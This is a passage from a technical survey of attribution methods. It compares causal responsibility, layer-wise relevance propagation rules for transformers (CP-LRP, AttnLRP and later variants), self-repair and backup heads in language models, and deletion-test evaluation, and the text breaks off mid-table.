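
| | AND | OR | Backup network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes according to single removals | x₁, x₂ | None | None |
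| Causes according to Halpern and Pearl | x₁, x₂ | x₁, x₂ | x₁ |
| Causes according to the modified definition | x₁, x₂ | The pair | x₁ |
| Responsibility of x₁ and x₂ | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 or 1/2, 0 |

The responsibility of x₁ in the backup network depends on which contingencies we allow. If we hold b at its actual value of 0, changing x₁ alone changes the score, so x₁ has a responsibility of 1. But the network never produces b = 0 when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1. If we exclude that combination, we have to change x₂ to make the score depend on x₁, and the responsibility of x₁ falls to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same choice for Suzy, where the questionable contingency is that Billy throws accurately and still misses.

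These disagreements continue. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several later refinements, including definitions of a cause as a necessary member of a sufficient set. All of these theories use counterfactuals, but not only the one in which a single feature is missing.

### Responsibility in image classifiers

The simplest application to images treats each pixel as an independent variable that is either visible or masked. *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021) defines a pixel's responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the size of the smallest set of other pixels needed to make it decisive. Computing exact values is infeasible because the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

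*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) presents ReX, a tool that approximates causal explanations. ReX divides an image into four rectangles, runs the classifier on every combination of visible and masked rectangles, and divides the important ones further. It averages each pixel's responsibility over many random starting divisions, then adds pixels from most to least responsible until the original class returns. Its explanations covered 3% to 5% of the image on average, less than those of the other black-box tools. In a photograph of a person standing in front of a bus, responsibility was high on both sides of the person, and the rear tyre alone was enough for the classifier to output "bus".

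ReX looks for sufficient regions, so it can find evidence that a single removal misses. However, its formal definition of responsibility and its printed algorithm give different values. The definition is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains the pixel, which gives 1/2 for the inputs of AND and 1 for those of OR. The algorithm uses 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other regions that have to be masked, which gives 1 for AND and 1/2 for OR. Chockler and colleagues present the algorithm as an approximation of the definition, but it reverses the order for these two functions.

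### Why dependence does not pass along a chain

Relevance propagation divides a score step by step, so interpreting the result counterfactually requires an argument that connects the steps. A tempting argument is that if removing an input would silence a hidden unit, and silencing that unit would eliminate the score, then removing the input would eliminate the score.

Mueller uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall to explain why this inference is invalid. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived without it.

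A linear version of the story is y = 1 − x + d, with d = max(0, x). The boulder is x = 1, the ducking is d = 1, and survival is y = 1. Setting d to 0 lowers y to 0. Setting x to 0 also lowers d to 0, but leaves y at 1. The 0-rule correctly gives x a total relevance of 0, the sum of −1 through the direct connection and +1 through d. Relevance propagation sums relevance over all paths between input and output, so it avoids the simple version of the fallacy.

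This protection can fail in two ways. First, a rule may ignore negative contributions. With α = 1 and β = 0, half of the output's relevance goes to the bias and half goes through d to x, so the boulder gets a relevance of 1/2, as if it had helped the hiker survive. Second, a removal may switch units on or off. In the backup network, removing x₁ sets s to zero, and setting s alone to zero eliminates the score. The 0-rule follows this chain and gives x₁ a relevance of 1, although removing x₁ has no effect on the score. The rule discards no contributions here, but the inactive unit b has no relevance to pass on, so the calculation doesn't account for what b would do if x₁ were removed.

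Both chains count as causal under Lewis's definition. This result is natural for Suzy's rock but odd for the boulder, so we cannot rely on a chain of dependences to identify causes, let alone to predict the result of a removal.

Halpern worked out conditions under which dependence carries over along a chain of variables. In one version, the middle variable must lie on every path from the first variable to the last, and the first must be able to give the middle one any of its possible values. Mueller considers this unlikely for individual neurons because so many paths bypass each one. A whole layer can lie on every path if no connections skip layers. LRP processes whole layers, but it assigns relevance to individual units, which the condition does not cover.

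Local dependences are still worth knowing. Mueller studied how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list, and looked for everything that influenced one internal feature that promotes the next number. The search found a sequence of features, first for individual numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing lists. An earlier analysis of the same behaviour had kept only features that affected the output, and it did not show what produced this feature. However, an explanation that includes local dependences quickly grows too large to read.

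### Self-repair in language models

Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet found strict overdetermination in large language models, where several components tend to contribute to an effect, but researchers had already documented preemption. These models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers, which move information between word positions, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, from which the model computes a score for each possible next word.

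In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance in a model with 7 billion parameters. The direct effect is the amount the layer's output adds to the score of the predicted word, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is the change in that score when they replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because damage can spread.

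This happened because later layers compensated. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. Some late MLP layers normally lower the favoured word's score, and they lowered it less after an attention layer that promoted the word was removed. Across 1,209 factual prompts, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle layers. Dropout, a training technique that randomly disables units, could not explain this compensation because the model was trained without it.

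Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same pattern in several model families, on ordinary text, when they ablated individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from word to word, and ablating a head sometimes raised the score.

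Part of self-repair comes from normalization. Before computing scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this. A small ablation effect can therefore reflect a change of scale, even when no other component takes over the head's role.

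### Dormant backups and standing counterweights

The clearest case of a backup is in GPT-2-small, on the same recipient-naming task that Li and Janson used. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that three heads perform much of this task by copying the name to the output. The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one is originally 2.57, and ablating all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight documented backup heads make up for the loss. Ablating the three together with the eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

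Gong and colleagues also prove that no score based on a unit's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant unit. In the backup network at (1, 1), unit b has zero activation, ablation effect and relevance, as it would if it had no connection to the output. Its gradient does reveal the connection, because the output would rise if b did, but in the networks covered by the proof, the backup and the irrelevant unit have identical gradients too. Gong and colleagues instead measure how much each head's ablation effect grows after the main heads are removed. This measure ranked a documented backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, which suggests that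 the measure detects something specific to this circuit.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, show that the direction of a test affects which components it finds. Replacing parts of an intact run with activations from an altered input finds all the members of an AND arrangement but can miss members of an OR. Restoring original activations in the altered run does the reverse. Using both tests, they found that OR arrangements in language models typically connect backup paths for the same function. This leaves open whether the models contain strict overdetermination, because a backup that acts only when the main path fails gives the same pattern.

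Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) give a different account of self-repair in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. They changed this signal gradually from its actual value to its value for the opposite statement, instead of deleting it. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of those worked against the signal. On this account, such components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and an ablation only removes that opposition.

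If this is right, much of self-repair resembles the boulder more than Suzy's rock. A method that adds up positive and negative paths can in principle represent opposition already present in the intact model, while a rule that drops negative contributions cannot. The straight line held only within the range of values the neurons naturally take, and Ahmad and colleagues had chosen the components for their connection to words about truth. In GPT-2-small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same linear pattern. Some of the "dormant" backups may therefore be active in the intact model, but this would not make their response to every ablation linear.

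Inputs can have substitutes as well. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, deleted, replaced or misspelled words in questions given to five language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The models often still answered correctly. A small leave-one-out effect may therefore mean only that the model could do without the word. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the general point that a component may have had a role even if behaviour doesn't change after an intervention.

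### Contribution as a separate quantity

A defender of relevance can argue that if removal misses causes that have backups, a method that disagrees with removal is not necessarily wrong. In the backup network, s supplied the whole score, so a relevance of 1 for x₁ correctly describes what happened on this input, even though removing x₁ would leave the score unchanged (a leave-one-out effect of 0). Exchanging x₁ and x₂ in the formulas gives a network that responds identically to every combination of removals at (1, 1), but in which x₂ has all the relevance. Removing inputs therefore cannot detect a real difference between the two networks.

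This reply is correct but incomplete. We can test contribution in this sense counterfactually by removing x₁ while holding b at its actual value, and the score then falls by 1. McGrath and colleagues' direct effect uses the same idea. But this test creates an internal state that the network would not produce by itself, and it answers a different question from the one that the usual justification raises. Someone who deleted x₁ because of its relevance, expecting the score to disappear, would find that it did not.

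The reply also does not support every relevance value. In AND, each input receives a relevance of one half, but its direct effect is 1, because its full effect is 1 and there is no backup to hold fixed. The halves are averages over different situations, chosen so that they add up to the score. One can defend them as a fair division of the score, but they do not measure what either input did in this case.

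Mueller mentions a theory of causation that does not seem to give relevance firmer support. The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed that a cause passes a conserved quantity to its effect, as one billiard ball passes momentum to another. Mueller asks what this quantity could be in a transformer. Many propagation rules conserve relevance, but the amount that flows between two units depends on the rule, whereas physicists can measure momentum without first deciding how to share it out. The forward run also carries activations from one unit to the next, not relevance, which the method calculates from the activations afterwards.

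## Relevance propagation in transformers

In the networks considered so far, each unit multiplies activations by fixed weights. A transformer also multiplies activations by one another and divides them by a quantity that depends on the activations. The usual propagation rules were made for weighted sums and do not cover either operation, so applying layer-wise relevance propagation to a language model requires new rules.

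### Attention, normalisation and gates

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of activations for each one. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by learned weights to get three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of token j with the key of every token i:

zⱼᵢ = qⱼ·kᵢ / √d,  Aⱼᵢ = exp(zⱼᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zⱼₖ),  oⱼ = Σᵢ Aⱼᵢvᵢ.

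Here zⱼᵢ is an attention score and d is the number of entries in a key. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights Aⱼᵢ, and the head's output oⱼ is the average of the values vᵢ weighted by Aⱼᵢ.

Suppose a head compares one query with two tokens. Token 1 has an attention score of 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) and a value of 8, and token 2 has a score of 0 and a value of 4. The attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 6 + 1 = 7.

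Transformers also contain normalisation layers. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Many recent models also have gated MLP layers, in which each unit multiplies two activations after passing one of them, the gate, through a smooth function similar to the ReLU.

### Where conservation fails

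In a product ab, the slope with respect to a is b. Gradient times input therefore assigns the whole product to a and again to b, which doubles the total relevance. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) prove in *AttnLRP* that the epsilon rule also doubles relevance in attention if one applies it to each factor while treating the other as a weight. These doubled values are the correct leave-one-out effects, as in the earlier example of a gate and a signal. A rule for products therefore can't both match these effects and conserve relevance.

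In the example head, gradient times input assigns 6 and 1 to the two values, and these already add up to the output. It also assigns 0.82 to the query and 0.82 to the key of token 1, which brings the total to 8.65. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) show in *XAI for Transformers* that this excess depends on the covariance between the attention scores and the token vectors. They expect the covariance to be nonzero in practice, since the scores are functions of the vectors.

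Normalisation has the opposite effect. Ali and colleagues prove that under gradient times input, LayerNorm passes on only a fraction ε/(ε + Var) of the relevance, where Var is the variance of the entries and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.000001 and a variance of 1, that is about a millionth. The fraction is so small because the total relevance under gradient times input measures how the output responds when all inputs grow in proportion, and doubling every entry leaves the normalised vector almost unchanged.

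### CP-LRP: freezing the weights and the scale

Ali and colleagues' remedy, now usually called CP-LRP (for conservative propagation), treats the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants during the backward pass. Attention then becomes a linear layer, and the 0-rule applies to it:

R(vᵢ) = Σⱼ (Aⱼᵢvᵢ / oⱼ) R(oⱼ).

In the example, the values receive relevance of 6 and 1, and the query and keys receive none. The method is also easy to program, because it just involves marking the two quantities as constants and computing gradient times input as usual.

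Ali and colleagues tested the two changes separately by starting from an empty text and restoring the most relevant words first. On single sentences from film reviews, the average probability of the correct class was 0.847 with plain gradient times input, 0.855 with only the attention weights frozen, 0.907 with only the normalisation frozen, and 0.908 with both frozen. Nearly all of the improvement on these sentences came from freezing the normalisation. On full-length reviews, freezing the attention weights alone made the result slightly worse. Freezing both gave the best result on all nine datasets.

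Freezing the normalisation factor still leaves out part of what a removal does. Suppose a layer divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, and the score is the first entry of the result, 0.6. With the factor frozen at 1/5, the first input gets a relevance of 0.6 and the second gets 0. But setting the second input to zero reduces the length to 3 and raises the score to 1. The frozen rule misses this because the second input lowers the score only by lengthening the vector. Part of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured in language models works the same way.

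Results for CP-LRP also depend on how it is implemented. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations used LRP rules only in the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the activation functions of the MLP layers.

### AttnLRP: splitting products and expanding the softmax

Achtibat and colleagues object that CP-LRP cannot explain why a head attended to one token rather than another, because queries and keys never receive relevance. Their method, AttnLRP, splits the relevance of each product equally between its factors. For attention this gives

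R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ Aⱼᵢvᵢₚ R(oⱼₚ) / (2oⱼₚ),

where p runs over the entries of the value vector and the small stabilising constant is left out. The rule for the values is the same, with the sum over j instead. Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with Shapley values. With a baseline of zero, a product of N factors is zero unless all of them are present, so symmetry gives each factor 1/N of the total.

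The attention weights then pass their half back through the softmax. AttnLRP uses a Taylor expansion at the actual attention scores, which gives

R(zⱼᵢ) = zⱼᵢ (R(Aⱼᵢ) − Aⱼᵢ Σₖ R(Aⱼₖ)).

This rule does not pass on all the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues assign the rest to an implicit bias, because a softmax over N scores returns 1/N for each even when every score is zero. They also tried two rules that conserve relevance strictly, which produced relevances of up to about ±10¹⁵ on a question about Mount Everest, compared with −4 to 4 for AttnLRP and CP-LRP. The strict rules can assign relevance to an attention score of zero, and the next backward step then divides by that zero.

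For normalisation, AttnLRP keeps CP-LRP's solution and derives it from a Taylor expansion at a vector of zeros. The derivation does little to support the solution. With ε = 0.000001 and a variance of 1, the expansion's linear term is about 1,000 times the actual output. Achtibat and colleagues either drop the large remainder or assign it to the same entry as the linear term. Either way, each entry keeps all its relevance, whatever the linear term is.

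Achtibat and colleagues compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP by deleting tokens in order of relevance and measuring the area between two curves, one for deleting the least relevant tokens first and one for deleting the most relevant first. For next-word prediction with LLaMa 2-7b, the score was 7.85 for CP-LRP, 9.49 with AttnLRP's rules in the attention layers, and 10.93 with its rules in the gated layers too. (CP-LRP did not originally cover gates, so they extended it by treating gates as constants.) On an image model with standard attention and no gates, the two methods scored almost the same, at 6.19 and 6.06, when both used the gamma rule in the linear layers. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in such models when computing time matters.

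They also changed some neurons that AttnLRP had identified. Given "The ice bear lives in the", a small language model predicted "Arctic". After they switched off a neuron associated with cold places and strongly amplified another associated with sweets, the model continued a similar prompt with a candy store. This shows that the neurons influence the output, but because they changed both together, it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the first.

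### What each method holds fixed

We can compare these relevances with actual removals in the example head. AttnLRP assigns relevances of 3 and 0.5 to the values and 0.41 to the attention score of token 1. Half of the 0.41 goes to the query and half to the key of token 1, so token 1 gets 3.21 in total.

| Removal | Effect on the output | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of token 1 set to zero, attention weights fixed | 6 | 6 | 3 |
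| Value of token 2 set to zero, attention weights fixed | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Attention score of token 1 set to zero | 1 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Token 1 masked, so that all attention goes to token 2 | 3 | 6 | 3.21 |
| Token 2 masked, so that all attention goes to token 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Within one head, CP-LRP gives the exact counterfactual effect of erasing a token's contribution while holding the attention pattern fixed. This resembles the direct effect that McGrath and colleagues measured. In a real network, deleting the token would also redistribute its attention weight among the remaining tokens. In the last row, deleting token 2 raises the output to 8, but both methods give that token positive relevance.

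AttnLRP gives each of the two factors in a product half of the product's relevance. This half is an average over the two orders of removal. Removing a factor first eliminates the whole product, while removing it second has no effect because the product is already gone. The half therefore does not correspond to any single removal. AttnLRP can give some relevance to a token that only directs attention elsewhere, which CP-LRP cannot do within a head, but it lacks CP-LRP's exact interpretation.

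### Multiplying three numbers in two ways

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the equal split violates implementation invariance. Its example is the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the 4 receives 12, and the 2 and the 3 receive 6 each. If the network multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 receives 12 instead. The general rule for N factors gives each of the three numbers 8.

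| Calculation | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| All three in one step | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out effects | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

AttnLRP's rule applies the Shapley value to each product separately, so it has the flaw that Sundararajan and Najmi found in layer-by-layer Shapley values. CP-LRP has the same flaw, because the function x₁x₂x₃ does not determine which factor is the weight and which is the content.

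To see whether this matters outside arithmetic, You and colleagues built two attention networks without a softmax. One computed (QKᵀ)V and the other Q(KᵀV), which are equal (Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values of all tokens). The networks shared their weights and classified small images of handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. Although they gave the same output for every image, AttnLRP's relevances for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79.

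The correlation with the leave-one-out effects was even lower, at 0.07 for one version and −0.07 for the other. Integrated Gradients gave identical results for both versions, as it must, but its correlation with the leave-one-out effects was −0.37. A method can therefore pass the invariance test and still disagree with removal. The negative sign is hard to interpret, because You and colleagues scaled each set of attributions to add up to 1, which reverses all the signs if the original total is negative.

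### Comparing relevance with single deletions

Real transformers have a softmax between the two products, so You and colleagues could not rearrange the products in the same way. They compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP on BERT, an older 12-layer language model, using film-review sentences from SST and full reviews from IMDB. They measured leave-one-out effects by masking one token at a time. They also deleted many tokens in order of relevance and recorded the gap between deleting the least relevant tokens first and deleting the most relevant first.

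| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention Rollout (multiplies attention weights across layers) | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out effects | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

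CP-LRP matches the effects of removing single tokens much better than AttnLRP on SST, but the two are practically equal on IMDB. By deletion gap, AttnLRP is slightly ahead on SST and CP-LRP is ahead on IMDB. Ranking tokens by their leave-one-out effects gives a smaller deletion gap than either method on both datasets, and one less than half as large on IMDB. A ranking that predicts the effect of removing many tokens can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of removing one. Even the best correlation with the leave-one-out effects, 0.52, corresponds to only about a quarter of their variance.

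You et al. attribute AttnLRP's lower correlation mainly to the softmax. One of their reasons is that a softmax gives equal weights when all the attention scores are zero, so LRP would spread relevance evenly over inputs that do not matter. This does not fit AttnLRP's softmax rule very well, because the rule multiplies by the attention score and therefore passes no relevance back when the score is zero.

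Their other reason, that a linear approximation fails for large changes, is more convincing. Suppose both attention scores in the example head are 10. The weights are then equal and the output is 6. AttnLRP gives the two scores relevances of 5 and −5, but setting one of them to zero changes the output by only 2. If both scores were 0, the weights and output would be the same, but both relevances would be 0. Attention scores, like class scores, have no natural zero. (If the extra 10 comes from a bias in the keys, it cancels by the time relevance reaches the tokens, so it only distorts explanations of the scores themselves.)

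The softmax also lets one token substitute for another. If both tokens had a value of 8, lowering one attention score would move weight to the other token and leave the output at 8. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair and finds that it makes gradients vanish for influential attention scores. Its method changes the softmax temperature in the backward pass, among other adjustments.

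However, the comparison on BERT cannot separate the effect of the softmax rule from that of the equal split. Switching from AttnLRP to CP-LRP removes the relevance that flows through the softmax, but it also doubles the relevance that the values receive. You and colleagues acknowledge that the difference reflects both changes. A version that split each product's relevance equally and then discarded the attention weights' half would have tested the softmax rule on its own.

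You et al. also switched layers to CP-LRP's treatment one at a time and in groups. On SST, changing only layer 10 raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32, the largest effect of any single layer. Changing layers 7 to 12 raised it to 0.55, slightly more than changing all twelve, while changing layers 1 to 6 raised it only to 0.29. They conclude that the problem is concentrated in the middle and later layers.

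On IMDB, their figures support this only for the middle layers. Changing the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, while changing only the first seven to nine gave the best results, about 0.30. This evidence is not enough to recommend one treatment for early layers and another for late ones.

You et al. also acknowledge that they tested only BERT and a simple linear attention network, that masking can produce inputs unlike the training data, and that they do not offer a solution. They do suggest treating a larger attention block as a single operation. For the product of three numbers, this would give 8 to each factor regardless of the order of multiplication, which restores invariance but still does not match the leave-one-out effects of 24.

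The AttnLRP group does not appear to have published a reply. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), a more recent paper from the same institute, holds the attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does, and describes the result as conditional on the attention pattern that occurred. On an image transformer, letting ordinary gradients flow through the attention block lowered the method's score for locating objects from 0.711 to 0.624. This gives some support for freezing the weights, but the experiment tested neither AttnLRP's rules nor agreement with removal.

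### Later variants

Researchers have continued to extend these rules. *Revisiting LRP* notes that earlier versions for transformers ignore the positional encoding, which tells the model where each token stands, and so lose some of the relevance. Others use the relevances to change a model's behaviour. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, adjust keys and values while a model answers so that AttnLRP assigns more relevance to the image or sound. This reduced invented content on several benchmarks, but that practical benefit does not require relevance to equal the effect of a removal.

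DynamicLRP, which Lee and Millan Arias (2025) introduced in *Always Keep Your Promises*, makes LRP easier to apply to new architectures. Earlier software needs a rule for each type of layer. DynamicLRP instead has rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, and applies them by following the record of operations that deep-learning software keeps for computing gradients. This record often lacks activations that LRP needs. For instance, it can omit the inputs to an addition, because the gradient does not depend on them. When activations are missing, DynamicLRP postpones the calculation, continues backwards until it can recover them, and then fills in the postponed relevances.

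DynamicLRP's rules covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for text, images and sound. In deletion tests, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP on an image transformer, where it skipped the softmax. On an older image network, it scored 1.77, compared with 1.69 for an existing LRP library. When it explained answers to reading-comprehension questions, the token it rated most relevant was inside the correct answer about 94% of the time for one model and 95% for another.

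None of this answers You and colleagues' objection, since (x₁x₂)x₃ and x₁(x₂x₃) are different sequences of operations. DynamicLRP may make the problem worse for additions, because Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to absolute values, the rule that Bach and colleagues had rejected for linear classifiers. For example, in 5 − 3 + 2 = 4, adding the first two terms first gives the three terms relevances of 1.25, 0.75 and 2, while adding the last two first gives 3.33, 0.40 and 0.27. The 0-rule gives 5, −3 and 2 in either order, which are also the leave-one-out effects.

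*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh et al., 2026) propagates a direction backwards instead of relevance. The method starts with the vector that raises the predicted token's score and computes, layer by layer, which direction in the earlier activations would have raised that score. A component's relevance is the dot product of its output with this direction. The method keeps normalisation frozen and uses AttnLRP's approximation for the softmax.

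Layer-wise Target Propagation has an explicit setting for how relevance is divided between the factors of a product. In attention, a share p goes to the values and the rest to the queries and keys, and gated layers have a similar division. Setting p to 1 sends all the relevance through the values, as in CP-LRP, and the default of 0.5 resembles AttnLRP. When Jantsch and colleagues varied p on a set of factual prompts, relevance for input tokens was most faithful with p between 0.5 and 0.7, but relevance for heads and neurons was best at about 0.2. If the best division depends on what one wants to explain, it is hard to argue that the network itself determines a single correct division of the score.

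With p at 0.5, Jantsch and colleagues' method had the best overall deletion results for input tokens on three datasets with Llama-3.1-8B, although their main comparison did not include CP-LRP or AttnLRP. They also compared it with activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another input and runs the model again. For the same model's 1,024 attention heads on the recipient-naming task, the two methods' values had a correlation of 0.80 and shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, which they attribute to the roughly 900 heads with almost no effect. The method agreed with an intervention much better here than You and colleagues found for words, but this result is for heads rather than inputs, on one task in one model. Jantsch and colleagues did not rearrange the model's calculations, so the result also does not address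 implementation invariance.

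## Testing relevance by removing parts of the input

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. To choose between methods, researchers usually run a deletion test, which removes the parts with the highest relevance and measures how quickly the score falls. This test runs the network without the relevant parts, but it is not the full check that the removal argument needs, because it tests only the order of the relevances and its result depends on what replaces the removed parts.

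### How a deletion test works

The test has four steps:

1. Rank the features of an input by relevance.
2. Replace the most relevant feature with a value meant to carry no information, and record the score.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue down the ranking.
4. Summarise the resulting curve in one number, and average it over many inputs.

Removing features from most to least relevant produces the most-relevant-first curve, which should fall quickly. The least-relevant-first curve comes from the opposite order and should stay high. In the network with three inputs, the 0-rule gives relevances of 5, 2 and −3, which lead to these curves:

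| Features set to zero | Most relevant first | Score | Least relevant first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4 | none | 4 |
| 1 | x₁ | −1 | x₃ | 7 |
| 2 | x₁, x₂ | −1 | x₃, x₂ | 4 |
| 3 | all | 0 | all | 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | | 3.75 |

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, summarise the most-relevant-first curve by the area over it:

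AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), for k from 0 to L,

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k removals and L is the total number of removals. Here the AOPC is (0 + 5 + 5 + 4)/4 = 3.5. Other papers report the area under the same curve and call it the deletion score, so a lower value is better. The insertion score starts from an input made entirely of replacement values and restores the most relevant features first. In the small network, this gives scores of 0, 4, 7 and 4, which is the least-relevant-first curve in reverse. Insertion minus deletion is therefore the gap between the two curves, here 3.75 − 0.5 = 3.25.

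The terminology varies. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) calls the test pixel-flipping, while *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), a benchmark by Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, calls it selectivity. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports deletion and insertion scores for image classifiers, along with a version that tracks accuracy instead of the score.

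For text, researchers often select a fixed share of the words and report two differences in the model's output, usually the probability of the predicted class. Comprehensiveness is the original output minus the output without the selected words, and should be high. Sufficiency is the original output minus the output with only the selected words, and should be low. Selecting x₁ in the small network gives a comprehensiveness of 4 − (−1) = 5 and a sufficiency of 4 − 4 = 0. Selecting one input of the earlier AND function gives 1 for both, and selecting one input of OR gives 0 for both. The two scores therefore distinguish AND from OR, although both functions have the same Shapley values.

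### A test of order, not of amounts

The test uses the relevance values only to order the features, so very different values can give the same result if they produce the same order.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-rule | 5 | 2 | −3 | 3.5 |
| Alpha-beta in the lower layer, α = 2, β = 1 | 8 | 3.33 | −7.33 | 3.5 |
| RISE | 4.25 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Size of the slope | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2.75 |
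| Shares by size of term | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.75 |

The top three methods all remove the inputs in the best possible order, but they disagree about whether x₃ supports the score. A good result is therefore evidence only for the ranking. It does not show that removing x₁ would lower the score by 5 points rather than 8, and it cannot support conservation, because multiplying every relevance by ten would not change the result. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds that the test treats features as if they acted separately, although each removal after the first is made on an already altered input.

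For the same reason, a method can correctly predict the effect of removing each input alone and still fail this test, where a lower average score is better. Suppose the score is 3 × OR(x₁, x₂) + x₃, with all three inputs at 1. The score is 4, and the leave-one-out effects are 0, 0 and 1, because x₁ and x₂ can replace each other. Ranking by these effects removes x₃ first, which gives scores of 4, 3, 3 and 0, with an average of 2.5. The Shapley values are 1.5, 1.5 and 1. Ranking by them removes x₃ last, which gives scores of 4, 4, 1 and 0, with an average of 2.25.

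The gap between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first averages is −0.25 for the leave-one-out ranking and +0.25 for the Shapley ranking. A random order has an average gap of zero, so the leave-one-out ranking does worse than chance here, even though it uses the exact effect of each single removal. Redundant words may partly explain why You and colleagues found that leave-one-out effects ranked tokens worse than LRP did.

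### From scene photographs to single cells

Samek and colleagues used the test to compare LRP with two heatmap methods from 2013, sensitivity (the size of the slopes) and deconvolution (a backward pass that discards negative values). They used two existing classifiers and 5,040 photographs each from ImageNet, MIT Places and SUN397. They divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the 100 most relevant patches, 15.7% of the image, with random values. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results.

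LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, followed by deconvolution. Within LRP, the epsilon rule did slightly better than the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1. On SUN397, sensitivity did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues point out that sensitivity addresses a slightly different problem. Sensitivity also discards the sign of the slope, so it cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, which lowers its result in the small network. The comparison did not include gradient times input, which keeps the sign and equals the 0-rule in a ReLU network.

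In an example from biology, *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained on gene activity in individual cells. The Cell2Sentence family represents a cell as a list of gene names, with the most active first, while scGPT combines each gene's name with its level of activity. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each network's final layer to recognise cell types, and assigned the class score to the genes. They measured faithfulness by the gap between the areas under the two deletion curves.

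| Method | Cell2Sentence, Pythia-410M | Cell2Sentence, Gemma2-2B | scGPT, blood |
|---|---|---|---|
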